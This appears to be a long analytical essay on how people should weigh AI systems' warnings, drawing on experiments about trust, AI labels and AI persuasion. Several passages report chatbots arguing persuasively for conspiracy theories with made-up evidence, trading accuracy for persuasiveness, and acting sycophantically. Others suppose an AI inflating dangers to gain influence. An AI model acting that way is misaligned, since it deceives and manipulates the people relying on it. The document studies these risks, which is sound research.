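A minister who hears a handful of pandemic warnings a year is in a different position from a nurse who hears hundreds of alarms a shift. The minister could hear many more, however, because AI systems make warnings easy to produce. If every agency, company and campaign group runs its own system, the minister may start to dismiss AI warnings in general, as doctors often dismiss pop-up alerts. Warnings from a system with few false alarms would then be discounted because of other systems' mistakes.

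The public can also count a correct warning as a false alarm. A tornado warning covers a whole area, but a tornado damages only a narrow strip of it, so most households that take shelter will find their homes untouched even when the forecasters were right.

### Assistants that are consistently wrong

The alarms in these studies gave a signal but no argument for it. An AI system that writes its own warnings can also argue for them, which may lead people to keep heeding it despite a bad record. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on this.

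Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. They then discussed five of them, one at a time, with an adviser. In the first three experiments, the adviser was the language model GPT-4.5, and the researchers told it which answer to argue for. Depending on the participant's group, it was always right, right half the time or always wrong on the first four questions. On the fifth it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched to its answer. Only some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation.

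| Final question and adviser | Participants learned the correct answers? | Switched when adviser had always been right | Switched when adviser had been right half the time | Switched when adviser had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant unsure, AI adviser | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Participant unsure, AI adviser | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Participant confident and correct, AI adviser | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
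| Participant confident and correct, AI adviser | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |
| Participant confident, AI adviser | Yes | 90% | 55% | Not tested |
| Participant confident, human adviser | Yes | 51% | 45% | Not tested |

The first two rows come from separate experiments with 123 and 128 students. The next two come from an experiment that randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not, and to have a conversation or see only a one-line hint. The last two come from an experiment that used GPT-5 as the AI and included 386 American adults, some of whom acted as advisers.

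Participants who learned the correct answers relied less on an assistant that had been wrong, though 61% of those who were unsure still followed it after four consecutive errors. Without this feedback, the assistant's record had no detectable effect. The gap between 38% and 48% in the fourth row is small enough to be due to chance.

These results fit the quick loss of confidence that Dietvorst and colleagues found in 2015, since those participants also got feedback. But the loss was too large in 2015, when many people abandoned a model that was better than they were, and too small in 2026, when many people kept following an assistant that was always wrong.

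The AI's ability to argue probably accounts for some of this. In the experiment with 420 students, some participants saw only a one-line hint giving the AI's answer. Among those who received feedback, 6% followed the hint when earlier hints had all been wrong, compared with 21% of those who talked with an equally bad assistant. The stakes also differed. The 2015 participants were betting their bonuses, while Jones and colleagues paid nothing for correct answers and acknowledge that people might judge advice better when more depends on it.

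People who hear warnings of rare harms seldom get such feedback and are often unsure of their own view, so their situation is closest to the second row of the table, where the assistant's record made no difference. An AI system's past errors may therefore reduce the weight people give its warnings by less than the 2015 results suggest, and by less than they should. This could change if a newspaper or a political opponent publicised the errors. Jones and colleagues do not establish how much authority such a source would need.

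Opinion surveys could mislead an official who wants to predict how people will respond. In the first experiment, participants who had seen the assistant fail every time rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, but most still took its advice on the final question.

A good record helped the AI more than it helped people. GPT-5 persuaded 90% of participants on the final question when it had always been right, compared with 55% when it had been right half the time. The human advisers' record made no significant difference. But these advisers were ordinary participants who had to argue for an assigned answer, which about half the time differed from the one they had originally given. An epidemiologist who can explain why her last warning was right would probably gain more from her record than they did.

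These results suggest a rough adjustment to the earlier estimate for the lay public, which gave an AI system's warning a weight of 0.33. If people have clear evidence that the system is wrong about half the time, the weight might fall in the same proportion as GPT-5's success rate, which fell from 90% to 55%. The weight would then be about 0.20, and the citizen in the earlier example would move to 28% instead of 33%. If people have seen no such evidence, the weight should stay at 0.33. A good record justifies little increase, because GPT-5 persuaded 83% of the participants who disagreed with it on the first question, before it had any record.

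### Forecasts with public scores

Published scores could supply the feedback that most listeners lack. Scoring is easiest for weather. Meteorological agencies now use AI models and can compare each forecast with the actual weather within days. In forecasting tournaments, entrants give probabilities for future events in politics, economics and technology, and the organisers score them once the outcomes are known. In 2026 an AI entrant won one of the forecasting platform Metaculus's seasonal cups for the first time.

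A good score should increase trust among people who know about it. Jones and colleagues cite several experiments in which participants relied more on systems that they had seen perform more accurately, or that researchers had described as more accurate. Those were laboratory tasks, and officials may be harder to persuade. In a 2019 experiment, national security professionals discounted tournament forecasters' advice, but the experiment did not test whether publishing the forecasters' scores would have helped.

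An institution can make an AI system's warnings more reliable by checking them before issuing them. Suppose epidemiologists review all 585 warnings about disease clusters, and the epidemiologists are as accurate as the AI system but make errors independently of it. They would pass on 81 of the 90 correct warnings and about 25 of the 495 false alarms. About 77% of the warnings that reached the minister would be right, instead of 15%. However, 19 of the 100 dangerous clusters would go without a warning, instead of 10.

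The real gain would be smaller, because reviewers who look at the same data will make some of the same mistakes. Review can even do harm. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* reports that people working with an alarm system often detect problems less accurately than the system would alone, because they override it too often. An institution also puts its name on the warning, so the public will judge it partly by the institution's record, which helps only if that record is better than the AI system's, or better known.

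### When the harm is slow or has no precedent

A good score on ordinary questions is weak evidence of skill at forecasting rare catastrophes. One common measure, the Brier score, is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the true chance of an event is 70%, a forecaster who says 50% will score worse by an average of 0.04 than one who says 70%. If the true chance is 5%, a forecaster who says 1% will score worse by an average of only 0.0016 than one who says 5%. The second penalty is a twenty-fifth of the first, even though the forecaster understated the danger by a factor of five. An AI system could therefore win a forecasting tournament and still be poor at judging the small probabilities that matter most in warnings.

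Scoring the system only on rare dangers would avoid this problem, but there would be very few cases. Suppose it assesses 20 dangers a year, each with a 1% chance of being real. Over ten years, it would on average face two real dangers and raise about ten false alarms. A system that catches 90% of real dangers has an 81% chance of catching both, but one that catches only 60% still has a 36% chance. A perfect record over a decade would therefore do little to distinguish the two systems. Similarly, the early machine detection of the COVID-19 outbreak is only one success, so it can't establish how often such systems are right.

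Acting on warnings distorts the record further. A warning is a false alarm if the harm would not have come even if nobody had acted, but the public sees only that the harm didn't come. Suppose the ministry acted on all 585 warnings about disease clusters and its precautions always worked. The system would have prevented 90 disasters, but the public would see 585 warnings that no disaster followed and ten disasters that came without a warning, so the system would appear to have been wrong every time.

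A sender can reduce this problem by stating in advance what people should observe if the danger is real, even if the precautions work. For example, a warning about a virus could predict how many infections laboratories will find among travellers in the next two weeks, before any hospital is under strain. Researchers can also compare places that took precautions with similar places that didn't. Both methods suit epidemics better than a danger such as gradual disempowerment, which might take decades, would affect every country at once and has no agreed early signs.

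A harm without precedent also has no base rate, so the listener has to supply her own starting probability. And she can't assume the system's likelihood ratio for disease clusters applies to a different kind of danger. If she starts at 1% and thinks the ratio could be from 2 to 18, a warning should raise her estimate to between 2% and 15%. She has to examine the reasons the system gives to narrow that range.

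## Separating the force of the argument from the name of the source

The reasons given for a warning can persuade a listener whatever she thinks of its source. In the sunscreen experiment, people trusted a scientist more than a chatbot, but trust ratings don't measure persuasion. An AI system could be trusted less and still persuade more people if its arguments were good enough.

Researchers use two designs to separate the effect of an argument from the effect of its named source. In one, everyone reads the same text and only the stated author differs, so any difference in belief comes from the label. In the other, people hold a live conversation with an AI system or a person without learning which, so any difference comes from what their partner writes. A real warning from an AI system would combine both effects, because the system would write its own argument and the audience would usually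 know who wrote it.

### The same text under different labels

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested whether naming a policy message's source changes how persuasive it is. The language model GPT-4o wrote a message for each of four little-debated proposals, such as letting colleges pay student athletes, and 1,601 Americans each read one message. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no author. Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. It rose by 1.04 points less under the AI label than under the human one, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.89 points less to 0.80 points more, so the gap could be due to chance. Results were almost identical with the AI label and with no label.

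This result is compatible with the starting estimate for the lay public, which gave an expert's warning a weight of 0.40 and an AI system's 0.33. A proportional loss here would be about 1.7 points, well inside the interval. The experiment therefore makes a large penalty for AI unlikely but can't rule out a small one. Older participants responded about 3 points less to the AI label than to the human label.

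Labels may matter more when a text contains little argument. *More Human or More AI?* (2026) describes research in which "AI-generated" labels made people less likely to believe or share news headlines, because readers assumed that no human had been involved. A headline gives readers little to judge except its source, and so does a warning sent to the public as a phone alert.

The most worrying result on labels comes from a science communication study, Lin and Zhang's *Visible sources and invisible risks* (2026). They showed 433 people in China eight posts about food safety and disease prevention, styled like posts on the social media site Weibo. GPT-4 wrote all eight, four of them accurate and four based on debunked rumours. Each post appeared at random with or without a red notice that it had been detected as AI-generated, and participants rated its credibility from 1 to 5.

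The notice lowered the credibility of accurate posts by 0.21 points, and the published coefficients imply that it raised the credibility of false posts by about 0.71 points. Without the notice, participants rated accurate posts about 0.84 points above false ones. With it, they rated the two about the same. If warnings worked this way, an AI label would make people worse at telling true warnings from false ones, which would be more harmful than a uniform loss of trust.

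Lin and Zhang suggest that the notice made people think of machines as objective, which helped false posts that sounded factual, but also as cold, which hurt accurate posts that depended on good explanation. They did not test this account. They know of no earlier study with the same pattern, used only four false posts, and measured credibility with a single question. Until someone repeats the result, it is little more than a reason to test a label before using it.

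### Labels on a chatbot

A label seems to matter even less in conversation. In July 2026, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. Support rose by 12.6 points among people who saw no label and by 13.1 points among those who saw a prominent AI label. The label added almost no information, since at least 98% of participants in every group knew they had been talking to an AI. In the European Union, providers have had to tell users when they are talking to an AI since 2 August 2026, so a health agency there could not leave the information out. On this evidence, including it would do little to weaken the agency's warnings.

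A third group saw the same label together with the chatbot's instructions, which named the policy it would argue for and told it to hide its aim of persuading. In this group support rose by only 6.3 points. People also thought worse of the campaign behind the chatbot and favoured stronger penalties against it. An honest warning also tries to change what people do, but it does so openly. The experiment can't show how much of the smaller rise came from learning the chatbot's aim rather than from learning that it was told to hide it.

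*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), an experiment with 2,610 people, also found that a plain AI label did not change how people saw a chatbot. Labels describing the chatbot as sycophantic (prone to telling people what they seem to want to hear) lowered trust in it but did not reduce its influence. So learning about an AI system's motives can affect people more than learning that it is an AI, as *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* also suggests.

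### Conversations with an AI or a person

Interest in these conversations grew after 2024, when Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in *Science* that a chatbot could talk people out of conspiracy theories. Participants described a theory they believed, and the chatbot answered with evidence against it. *Just the Facts* (2026), by the same three researchers, gives the effects as 0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations, both unusually large. The results were surprising because many psychologists thought that such beliefs met emotional needs and that evidence could hardly shift them.

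*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people listened to the chatbot because it was a machine, with no political side and no power to embarrass them. All 955 participants talked to GPT-4o, but the researchers told some that it was an AI and others that it was an expert. Belief fell by about 10 points out of 100 for conspiracy theories and by about 5 for other claims that most experts reject, with no significant difference between the two descriptions.

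The researchers never said that the "expert" was human. In the "expert" group, 45% of participants clearly described their partner as a person and 21% suspected an AI. Excluding those who suspected an AI did not change the result, although people's suspicions may have depended on how the conversation went. Other evidence suggests that messages are slightly less persuasive when people think they come from an AI. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, concluded that their chatbots succeeded despite being perceived as AI. A working paper that Boissin and colleagues cite found that AI-written corrections were more persuasive when attributed to a human expert.

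If the label matters so little, the next question is who argues better. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, found that language models could be more persuasive than people who had a financial incentive to persuade. But those people were ordinary online workers, and a fairer test for warnings would compare the models with people who are good at persuasion.

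Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited such opponents for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Across four experiments, 6,923 people had 18,978 text conversations without learning whether their partner was an AI or a person. In the first three experiments, the partner argued for one of ten British policies. The table shows how much agreement with the policy changed, in points out of 100, compared with people who had chatted about something unrelated to politics.

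| Human persuaders | Number of persuaders | Change they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online participants | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policies, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them spent another eight hours practising against the AI and seeing what it would have written in their place. Their effect rose to 9.7 points, but the AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

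The AI's lead came from how much it could write. It typically replied with 294 words in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

For a warning that people can discuss with the sender, this reverses the starting estimate. The AI produced about 1.55 times as much change as the debaters. If that ratio applied to the citizen in the earlier example, an expert's weight of 0.40 would correspond to about 0.62 for the AI system, and the citizen would move from 20% to 45% instead of 36%. This estimate is probably too high. The debaters were strangers to the participants and lacked an epidemiologist's knowledge of the subject, and a doctor whom the citizen already knows might do much better. The estimate also assumes that people will talk to the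 system, but participants in the first three experiments were paid for their conversations, which lasted a median of 14 minutes.

The AI has less of an advantage in a written warning than in conversation. In earlier experiments with British adults, GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than through a 200-word message, and for GPT-4.5, a later model, the difference was 52%. A minister who reads a two-page brief gets none of the back-and-forth in which the AI did so well, and an epidemiologist with a week to write can include as many facts as she likes. The estimates of 0.40 and 0.33 still seem reasonable for a brief, though the gap may be slightly smaller.

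### From agreement to action

Nearly all of these experiments measured people's opinions a few minutes after the message or conversation. A warning has to affect a decision, which may come much later and require large sacrifices.

The fourth experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues measured real donations. After a conversation with either an AI or one of 18 canvassers, 2,888 people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the same charity for seven years. Compared with an unrelated conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI raised it by about 21 pence.

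These effects faded. The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. An AI system that warns about a danger years away would probably have to repeat the conversation, and nobody has tested whether repetition works.

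Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, studied the gap between agreeing and acting. They had AI models ask 14,779 British adults to support real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. A signature counted only if the person entered their name and email address on a separate website. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

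But in both experiments, there was almost no correlation between how much a version of the AI changed opinions and how much it increased signing. The second experiment compared eight strategies. Giving facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions and the worst way to get signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Helping people plan how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and a mixture of all the strategies raised it by 23.7. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it.

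This suggests writing different warnings for different listeners. A minister who doubts that the hospitals will be overwhelmed needs evidence. One who is already convinced may respond better to a specific first step, such as ordering a certain number of beds by Friday. This fits the advice to present a solution along with the problem. But signing a petition takes a minute and the donations came out of a bonus, so neither result shows what people would do if acting cost 25 million.

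### Arguing for false claims

The same skill makes the AI's arguments harder to rely on. If an AI system can argue as well for a false claim as for a true one, a listener who finds its argument convincing has learned very little about whether the danger is real, because they would have been about as likely to find it convincing if the danger were not real (a likelihood ratio near 1).

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested how close to 1 it might be. American participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a chatbot then argued either for it or against it. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false. The first three experiments used different versions of GPT-4o, with these results on a 100-point scale of belief:

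| Version of GPT-4o | Participants | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall in belief when it argued against | Clearly false claims when it argued for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 1,092 | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard | 814 | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| Told to use only accurate arguments | 818 | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |

In the first two experiments, the chatbot was about equally persuasive whether it argued for or against a theory. The only sign that truth helped was among the largest changes. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against a theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for one.

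People also seem unable to spot the false claims as they read them. In the conversations with debaters and canvassers, participants' sense that a partner had lied or made things up barely correlated (0.05) with the share of that partner's claims that were inaccurate. A minister who trusts herself to catch a bad argument from an AI system is probably overconfident.

Making an AI system more persuasive can also make it less accurate. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025; later published in *Science*) reports experiments in which 76,977 British adults talked to language models about 707 political issues. The researchers checked 466,769 of the models' claims. Telling the models to concentrate on facts and evidence made them 27% more persuasive than only telling them to be persuasive. But 62% of the claims from one version of GPT-4o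 were accurate with that instruction, compared with 78% with other instructions. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would change opinions by 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4, and that 29.7% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16.0%.

A company or campaign that selects its AI system for persuasiveness could therefore end up with a less truthful one without meaning to. A ministry runs the same risk if it chooses between systems by asking which brief its staff found most convincing.

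### What an honest system would give up

An AI system that made only accurate claims would lose little persuasiveness. In the third experiment by Costello and colleagues, telling the chatbot to be accurate cut the rise in belief in conspiracy theories by roughly two-thirds but had no significant effect on how persuasively it argued against them. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use made-up information, and it became no more persuasive. They took this to suggest that inaccurate claims are a by-product of making many claims and do not themselves add to persuasion.

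Their figures allow a rough estimate of how much persuasion would be lost without the inaccurate claims. The most persuasive combinations made 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, of which about 6.6 were inaccurate. Each additional claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion. Dropping all the inaccurate claims without replacing them would then reduce the 15.9-point effect by about 2 points, or an eighth. This treats a correlation as causal, so the true loss could be higher or lower.

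The loss is small because much of what persuades people is information, and accurate information is plentiful for most true claims. Costello, Pennycook and Rand found that belief in conspiracy theories fell further when the chatbot argued from facts, and that rapport, storytelling and appeals to empathy did not explain its success. In the contest with human experts, the average number of checkable claims per conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness between the groups of humans and versions of the AI, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%. People respond to statements that look like facts, so an honest system can do well but has no built-in advantage over a dishonest one.

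A system's refusals can be more informative than its arguments. In a fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues told four newer models to argue for conspiracy theories and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 argued for the theory in 97% of conversations. GPT-5.2 did in only 21% and mostly argued against the theory instead, which lowered belief by 14 points. If each model would always argue for a true claim, the fact that GPT-5.2 was arguing for a claim would have a likelihood ratio of about 4.7, enough to raise the minister's estimate from 20% to 54%. For Claude Opus 4.6 the ratio would be about 1.03, so her estimate should barely change. However, the conspiracy theories were mostly well-known falsehoods, and a model that refuses to defend those might still argue for a false warning about a new virus because it can't tell that the warning is false.

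Accurate claims are also not enough to make a warning honest. In the first three experiments, chatbots arguing for conspiracy theories raised belief by 5 to 12 points even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, mainly by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out context. A fact-checker who went through a warning written this way line by line might find no errors. A fully honest system would have to include the evidence against its conclusion, such as earlier outbreaks that looked similar but died out. None of these experiments measured how much less persuasive that would make the warning.

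The experiments also did not test a true warning. The chatbots that argued for a conspiracy theory claimed there was a hidden danger, while those that argued against it mostly reassured people, so the second group's advantage may have come partly from reassurance as well as accuracy. Participants were also reluctant to repeat the alarming claims. After Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro or Grok 4 had argued for a theory, belief rose by 16 to 23 points, but the share of participants who said they would post in favour of it rose by at most 9 percentage points, and none of those rises was statistically significant. A warning that depends on people passing it on could likewise fail to spread, even if most of those who hear it believe it.

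A convincing warning may also lose its effect after a reply. In the first experiment, a second conversation that corrected the chatbot's false claims lowered belief by 19.2 points, to below where it had started. This helps when the first argument was false. But chatbots argued about equally well for both sides, so a rival system telling the minister that the hospitals will cope might undo a true warning just as easily.

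## Discounting for self-interest when an AI system warns about AI

An AI system has no obvious stake in a warning about a virus, but when it warns about AI, people have reason to ask who gains if they believe it. Suppose it tells the minister that within ten years her officials will be unable to overrule the AI systems that run the health service, unless the government limits what those systems may decide. She could dismiss this as sales talk, lobbying, manipulation or a repetition of what people have written about AI. Evidence against one of these accusations may not rebut the others.

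### Four versions of the charge

An AI company benefits when people think its product is powerful, and a warning that the product might take over a health service makes it sound very powerful. The accusation of sales talk is most plausible when the system describes impressive abilities and recommends nothing that would cost the company money. It is less plausible when the system discloses an embarrassing fault, such as inventing patient records, or advises hospitals to stop buying it. The minister can also ask systems whose makers have nothing to sell her, such as a model that a university trained. If they give the same warning, the company's interest in sales probably doesn't explain it.

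In the public disputes of 2026 over AI companies' own warnings, the companies were also accused of lobbying. A large company can bear the costs of safety rules, such as testing and audits, more easily than a small rival, so it may gain from a warning that leads to regulation. But this casts more doubt on the remedy than on the danger. A company might exaggerate a danger to get a rule it wants, or it might attach a self-serving rule to a real danger. The minister should therefore judge the danger and the remedy separately. She could ask the system for a remedy that would burden its maker at least as much as the maker's rivals, and see whether it offers one.

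The warning might also serve the system's own aims. For example, an AI system that sought influence could exaggerate the danger from a rival's systems, or describe a threat that only more powerful AI could manage. Evidence of such aims would have to come from tests of how the system behaves when nobody appears to be checking, and from research on its internal workings, rather than from the company's finances. The system's recommendations are a simpler clue, since advice that would leave AI systems with more control deserves more suspicion than advice that would leave them with less. A second opinion from another copy of the same model would not help, because the copy would probably have the same aims.

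Critics can call the system an echo without claiming that it has a motive. A language model learns from text that people have written, including fiction and arguments about dangerous AI. It may also be sycophantic and agree with the person asking. In either case it might give the warning whether or not the danger is real. If it warns 85% of worried officials when the danger is real and 85% when it isn't, the likelihood ratio is 1, and a worried official learns nothing about the danger from the warning.

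Someone weighing an AI system's warning can easily test for sycophancy by having one colleague put the question neutrally and another put it as a firm sceptic. The influence of the training text is harder to remove. If the system is repeating arguments she has already heard from experts, those arguments may still be good, but she has already counted them. Ten systems that learned from the same books also provide much less evidence than ten independent witnesses.

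Self-interest could also be a reason to give the warning more weight. If people believe the warning, they may restrict the system, switch it off or buy less from its maker. The warning would then be testimony against interest, a statement that leaves the speaker worse off if it is believed. Because the sender had a reason to keep quiet, a listener should find such a warning more convincing than one from a sender with nothing at stake.

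### What a listener can learn from a biased sender

Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing by sending it and the listener can't verify it. The standard model comes from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). A sender knows something that a receiver doesn't and sends her a message, and she then takes an action that affects them both. Crawford and Sobel showed that in equilibrium, when neither side could do better by changing its strategy, the sender never reveals exactly what it knows. In effect, it reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in.

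Suppose the danger from AI is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. The minister wants her response to match the danger, while the system wants a response that is 0.1 higher. If she believed its reports, it would add 0.1 to each one. She would expect this and subtract 0.1, so the system would add more, and soon she could learn nothing from its exact figures.

The system can still credibly tell her whether the danger is "low" or "high". In the most informative equilibrium, "low" means below 0.3 and "high" means above it. The minister responds with the middle of the range, which is 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". If the danger is exactly 0.3, the system would like a response of 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65. When the danger is below 0.3 it prefers the response to "low", and when the danger is above 0.3 it prefers the response to "high", so it has no reason to mislead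 her about which range the danger is in.

If the system wanted a response only 0.01 too high, it could credibly distinguish up to seven ranges. If it wanted one 0.25 or more too high, the minister could learn nothing from its messages. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the sender can reveal everything when both sides want exactly the same thing, but its messages carry no information when one side's gain is always the other's loss. Modest self-interest therefore makes a warning less precise but not worthless. The minister might reasonably trust the system that the danger is serious and ignore its claim that the chance is 60%.

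In the cheap-talk model the sender can lie freely, which an honest AI system would not do. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts this model with an older approach in which speakers can withhold information but can't lie. The older approach is closer to the case of an honest system whose maker has an interest in the outcome. Such a system couldn't invent evidence of danger, but it could leave out contrary evidence, much as chatbots have used accurate claims to make misleading cases for conspiracy theories. The minister's best defence is to ask the system directly whether it knows of any contrary evidence. If it can't lie and declines to answer, she can infer that it probably knows of some. This works only if she has good reason to think it can't lie.

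The political scientists Arthur Lupia and Mathew McCubbins set out more general conditions for persuasion in *The Democratic Dilemma* (1998). A listener must think that the speaker knows something she doesn't and has a reason to tell the truth. Shared interests can supply that reason. Without them, outside forces can, such as a risk that someone will check the statement, a penalty for lying or a visible sacrifice made in order to speak. Most people can't tell whether an AI system shares their interests, so whether its warnings about AI persuade them depends heavily on these outside forces.

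### The same warning from three senders

A numerical example shows how much the sender's interest can matter. The minister initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is real. She could get the same warning from a sender with no stake, one that gains if she believes it, or one that loses if she does. The figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for any AI system.

| Sender | Warns when the danger is real | Warns when it is not | Likelihood ratio | Her estimate after a warning | Her estimate after silence |
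|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has no stake | 80% | 10% | 8 | 47% | 2% |
| Gains by warning | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 14% | 3% |
| Loses by warning | 30% | 1% | 30 | 77% | 7% |

The sender that gains misses the fewest real dangers, but it also warns in most of the harmless cases, so its warning barely changes her estimate. Its silence is more useful, because it stays silent only when it sees little sign of danger. The sender that loses is very convincing when it warns, but it fails to warn of 70% of real dangers, so its silence should hardly reassure her. A government that listened only to such senders would miss most of the dangers they knew about.

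The 77% depends heavily on how rarely the reluctant sender gives a false alarm. If carelessness led it to warn in 5% of harmless cases instead of 1%, the ratio would fall from 30 to 6 and her estimate would reach only 40%, less than after a warning from the sender with no stake.

A warning can make a suspicious listener less worried. Some studies have found that negative information about a candidate sometimes strengthens voters' good opinion of that candidate. Many researchers treat this as irrational, but *The Effect of Biased Communications On Both Trusting and Suspicious Voters* (Cohen, Redlawsk and Pierce, 2013) describes cases in which a rational voter would respond this way. The same could happen with AI. Suppose the minister thinks that companies talk about distant dangers mainly when they have no urgent ones to deal with, so that they warn in 40% of dangerous cases and 60% of harmless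 ones. The likelihood ratio is then about 0.67, and the warning should lower her estimate from 10% to 7%.

The example also shows why she might want a biased adviser. If precautions are worth taking only when the danger is more likely than not, a warning from the reluctant sender changes her decision, while one from the sender with no stake never does, because it leaves her estimate at 47%. In 1985 the political scientist Randall Calvert showed with a mathematical model that a rational decision-maker should sometimes favour advisers who share her leanings, even when their advice is no easier to get. Myers (1998) applied Calvert's argument to foreign policy in *When biased advice is a good thing*. An unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can alert a leader to the harm a policy would do, in a way that a neutral adviser's recommendation can't. A minister inclined to hand hospital management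 to AI might therefore learn most from a warning by someone known to favour AI.

The adviser's knowledge matters as well. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) models a leader who can consult an adviser on her own side, a better-informed adviser with a stronger bias, or both. As the informed adviser's bias grows, the leader may do best to stop consulting her ally, because this keeps the informed adviser truthful. If the bias grows further, she should drop the informed adviser instead. An AI system may well know more about AI than the ministry's own staff do, so a modest bias would not be enough reason to ignore it. But adding a loyal human adviser to check it does not always help.

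### When speakers argue against their own interest

Psychologists have tested whether people give more weight to speakers who argue against their own interest. In the best-known experiment, published by Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams in 1966, one speaker was a criminal. According to a textbook chapter in Rozenberg Quarterly, he was persuasive when he argued for stronger law enforcement. Arguing against his own interest seems to have made up for his low prestige and his lack of any special claim to honesty. By analogy, an AI system that people generally distrust might still persuade them that AI needs stricter limits.

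A 1978 experiment by Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken separated two reasons for discounting a speaker. Wood (1978) describes its design in *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change*. Participants read about a small town whose main company was polluting a river. A lawyer running for mayor gave a speech urging quick action to protect the environment. Some participants learned that he had worked for either industrial or environmental interests. Others learned that his audience was either the company's workers or a mix of environmentalists and people who depended on tourism.

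The lawyer persuaded participants less when his background or audience led them to expect what he said. If he had worked for environmental interests, they thought he was sincere but doubted that he saw the facts clearly. If he was speaking to environmentalists, they doubted that he meant what he said. Both doubts arise with AI. A system that echoes its training text resembles the sincere lawyer with a one-sided background, while a system whose maker wants sales resembles the lawyer trying to please his audience. Proof that a system is honest would remove doubts about its sincerity, but not about whether it sees the facts clearly.

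Wood then ran a follow-up with 288 women students, who read an interview in which a student argued for or against restricting pornography on campus. Some of them already knew his general views on free speech. When he took a position they would not have expected from those views, they thought him less biased and attributed his position more to the factual evidence. The effect on their own opinions was much weaker and only marginally significant, and one sentence in the thesis contradicts the discussion about its direction, so the study is better evidence about trust than about persuasion.

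Readers also remembered fewer of the student's arguments when his position was unexpected. Wood thinks they had already decided he was unbiased and so felt less need to examine what he said. If people respond to AI systems in the same way, they might not examine a system's arguments closely enough when it seems to be arguing against its own interest. But the topic did not matter much to these readers, and Wood cites earlier work on more important topics in which people remembered more when the speaker's position was unexpected.

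People discount a biased source even when they consider it expert. In *Source Credibility in Social Judgment*, Birnbaum and Stegner (1979) asked people to value used cars using estimates from friends of the buyer, friends of the seller and neutral sources, who differed in how much they knew about cars. Bias made more difference when the source was more expert. Their model explains this by supposing that people first correct an estimate for the source's bias and then weight it chiefly by the source's expertise.

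The citizen from the earlier sections could do the same with an AI system that puts a danger at 60%. If he starts at 20% and gives the warning a weight of 0.33, he moves to 33%. If he suspects the system of exaggerating by 20 points, he treats the 60% as 40% and moves to only 27%. At a weight of 0.62, a high estimate from the experiments on live conversation, he moves to 45% without that suspicion and 32% with it. The suspicion lowers his final estimate by about twice as much at the higher weight. As people come to think of AI systems as more expert, doubts about their motives will matter more.

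### Telling people that a chatbot may be biased

Two recent experiments tested what happens when people hear that a chatbot may be biased or have motives. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) studied 2,144 Americans who each held a belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Participants had a short conversation with ChatGPT, which argued for the economists' view under instructions to be persuasive without making up evidence.

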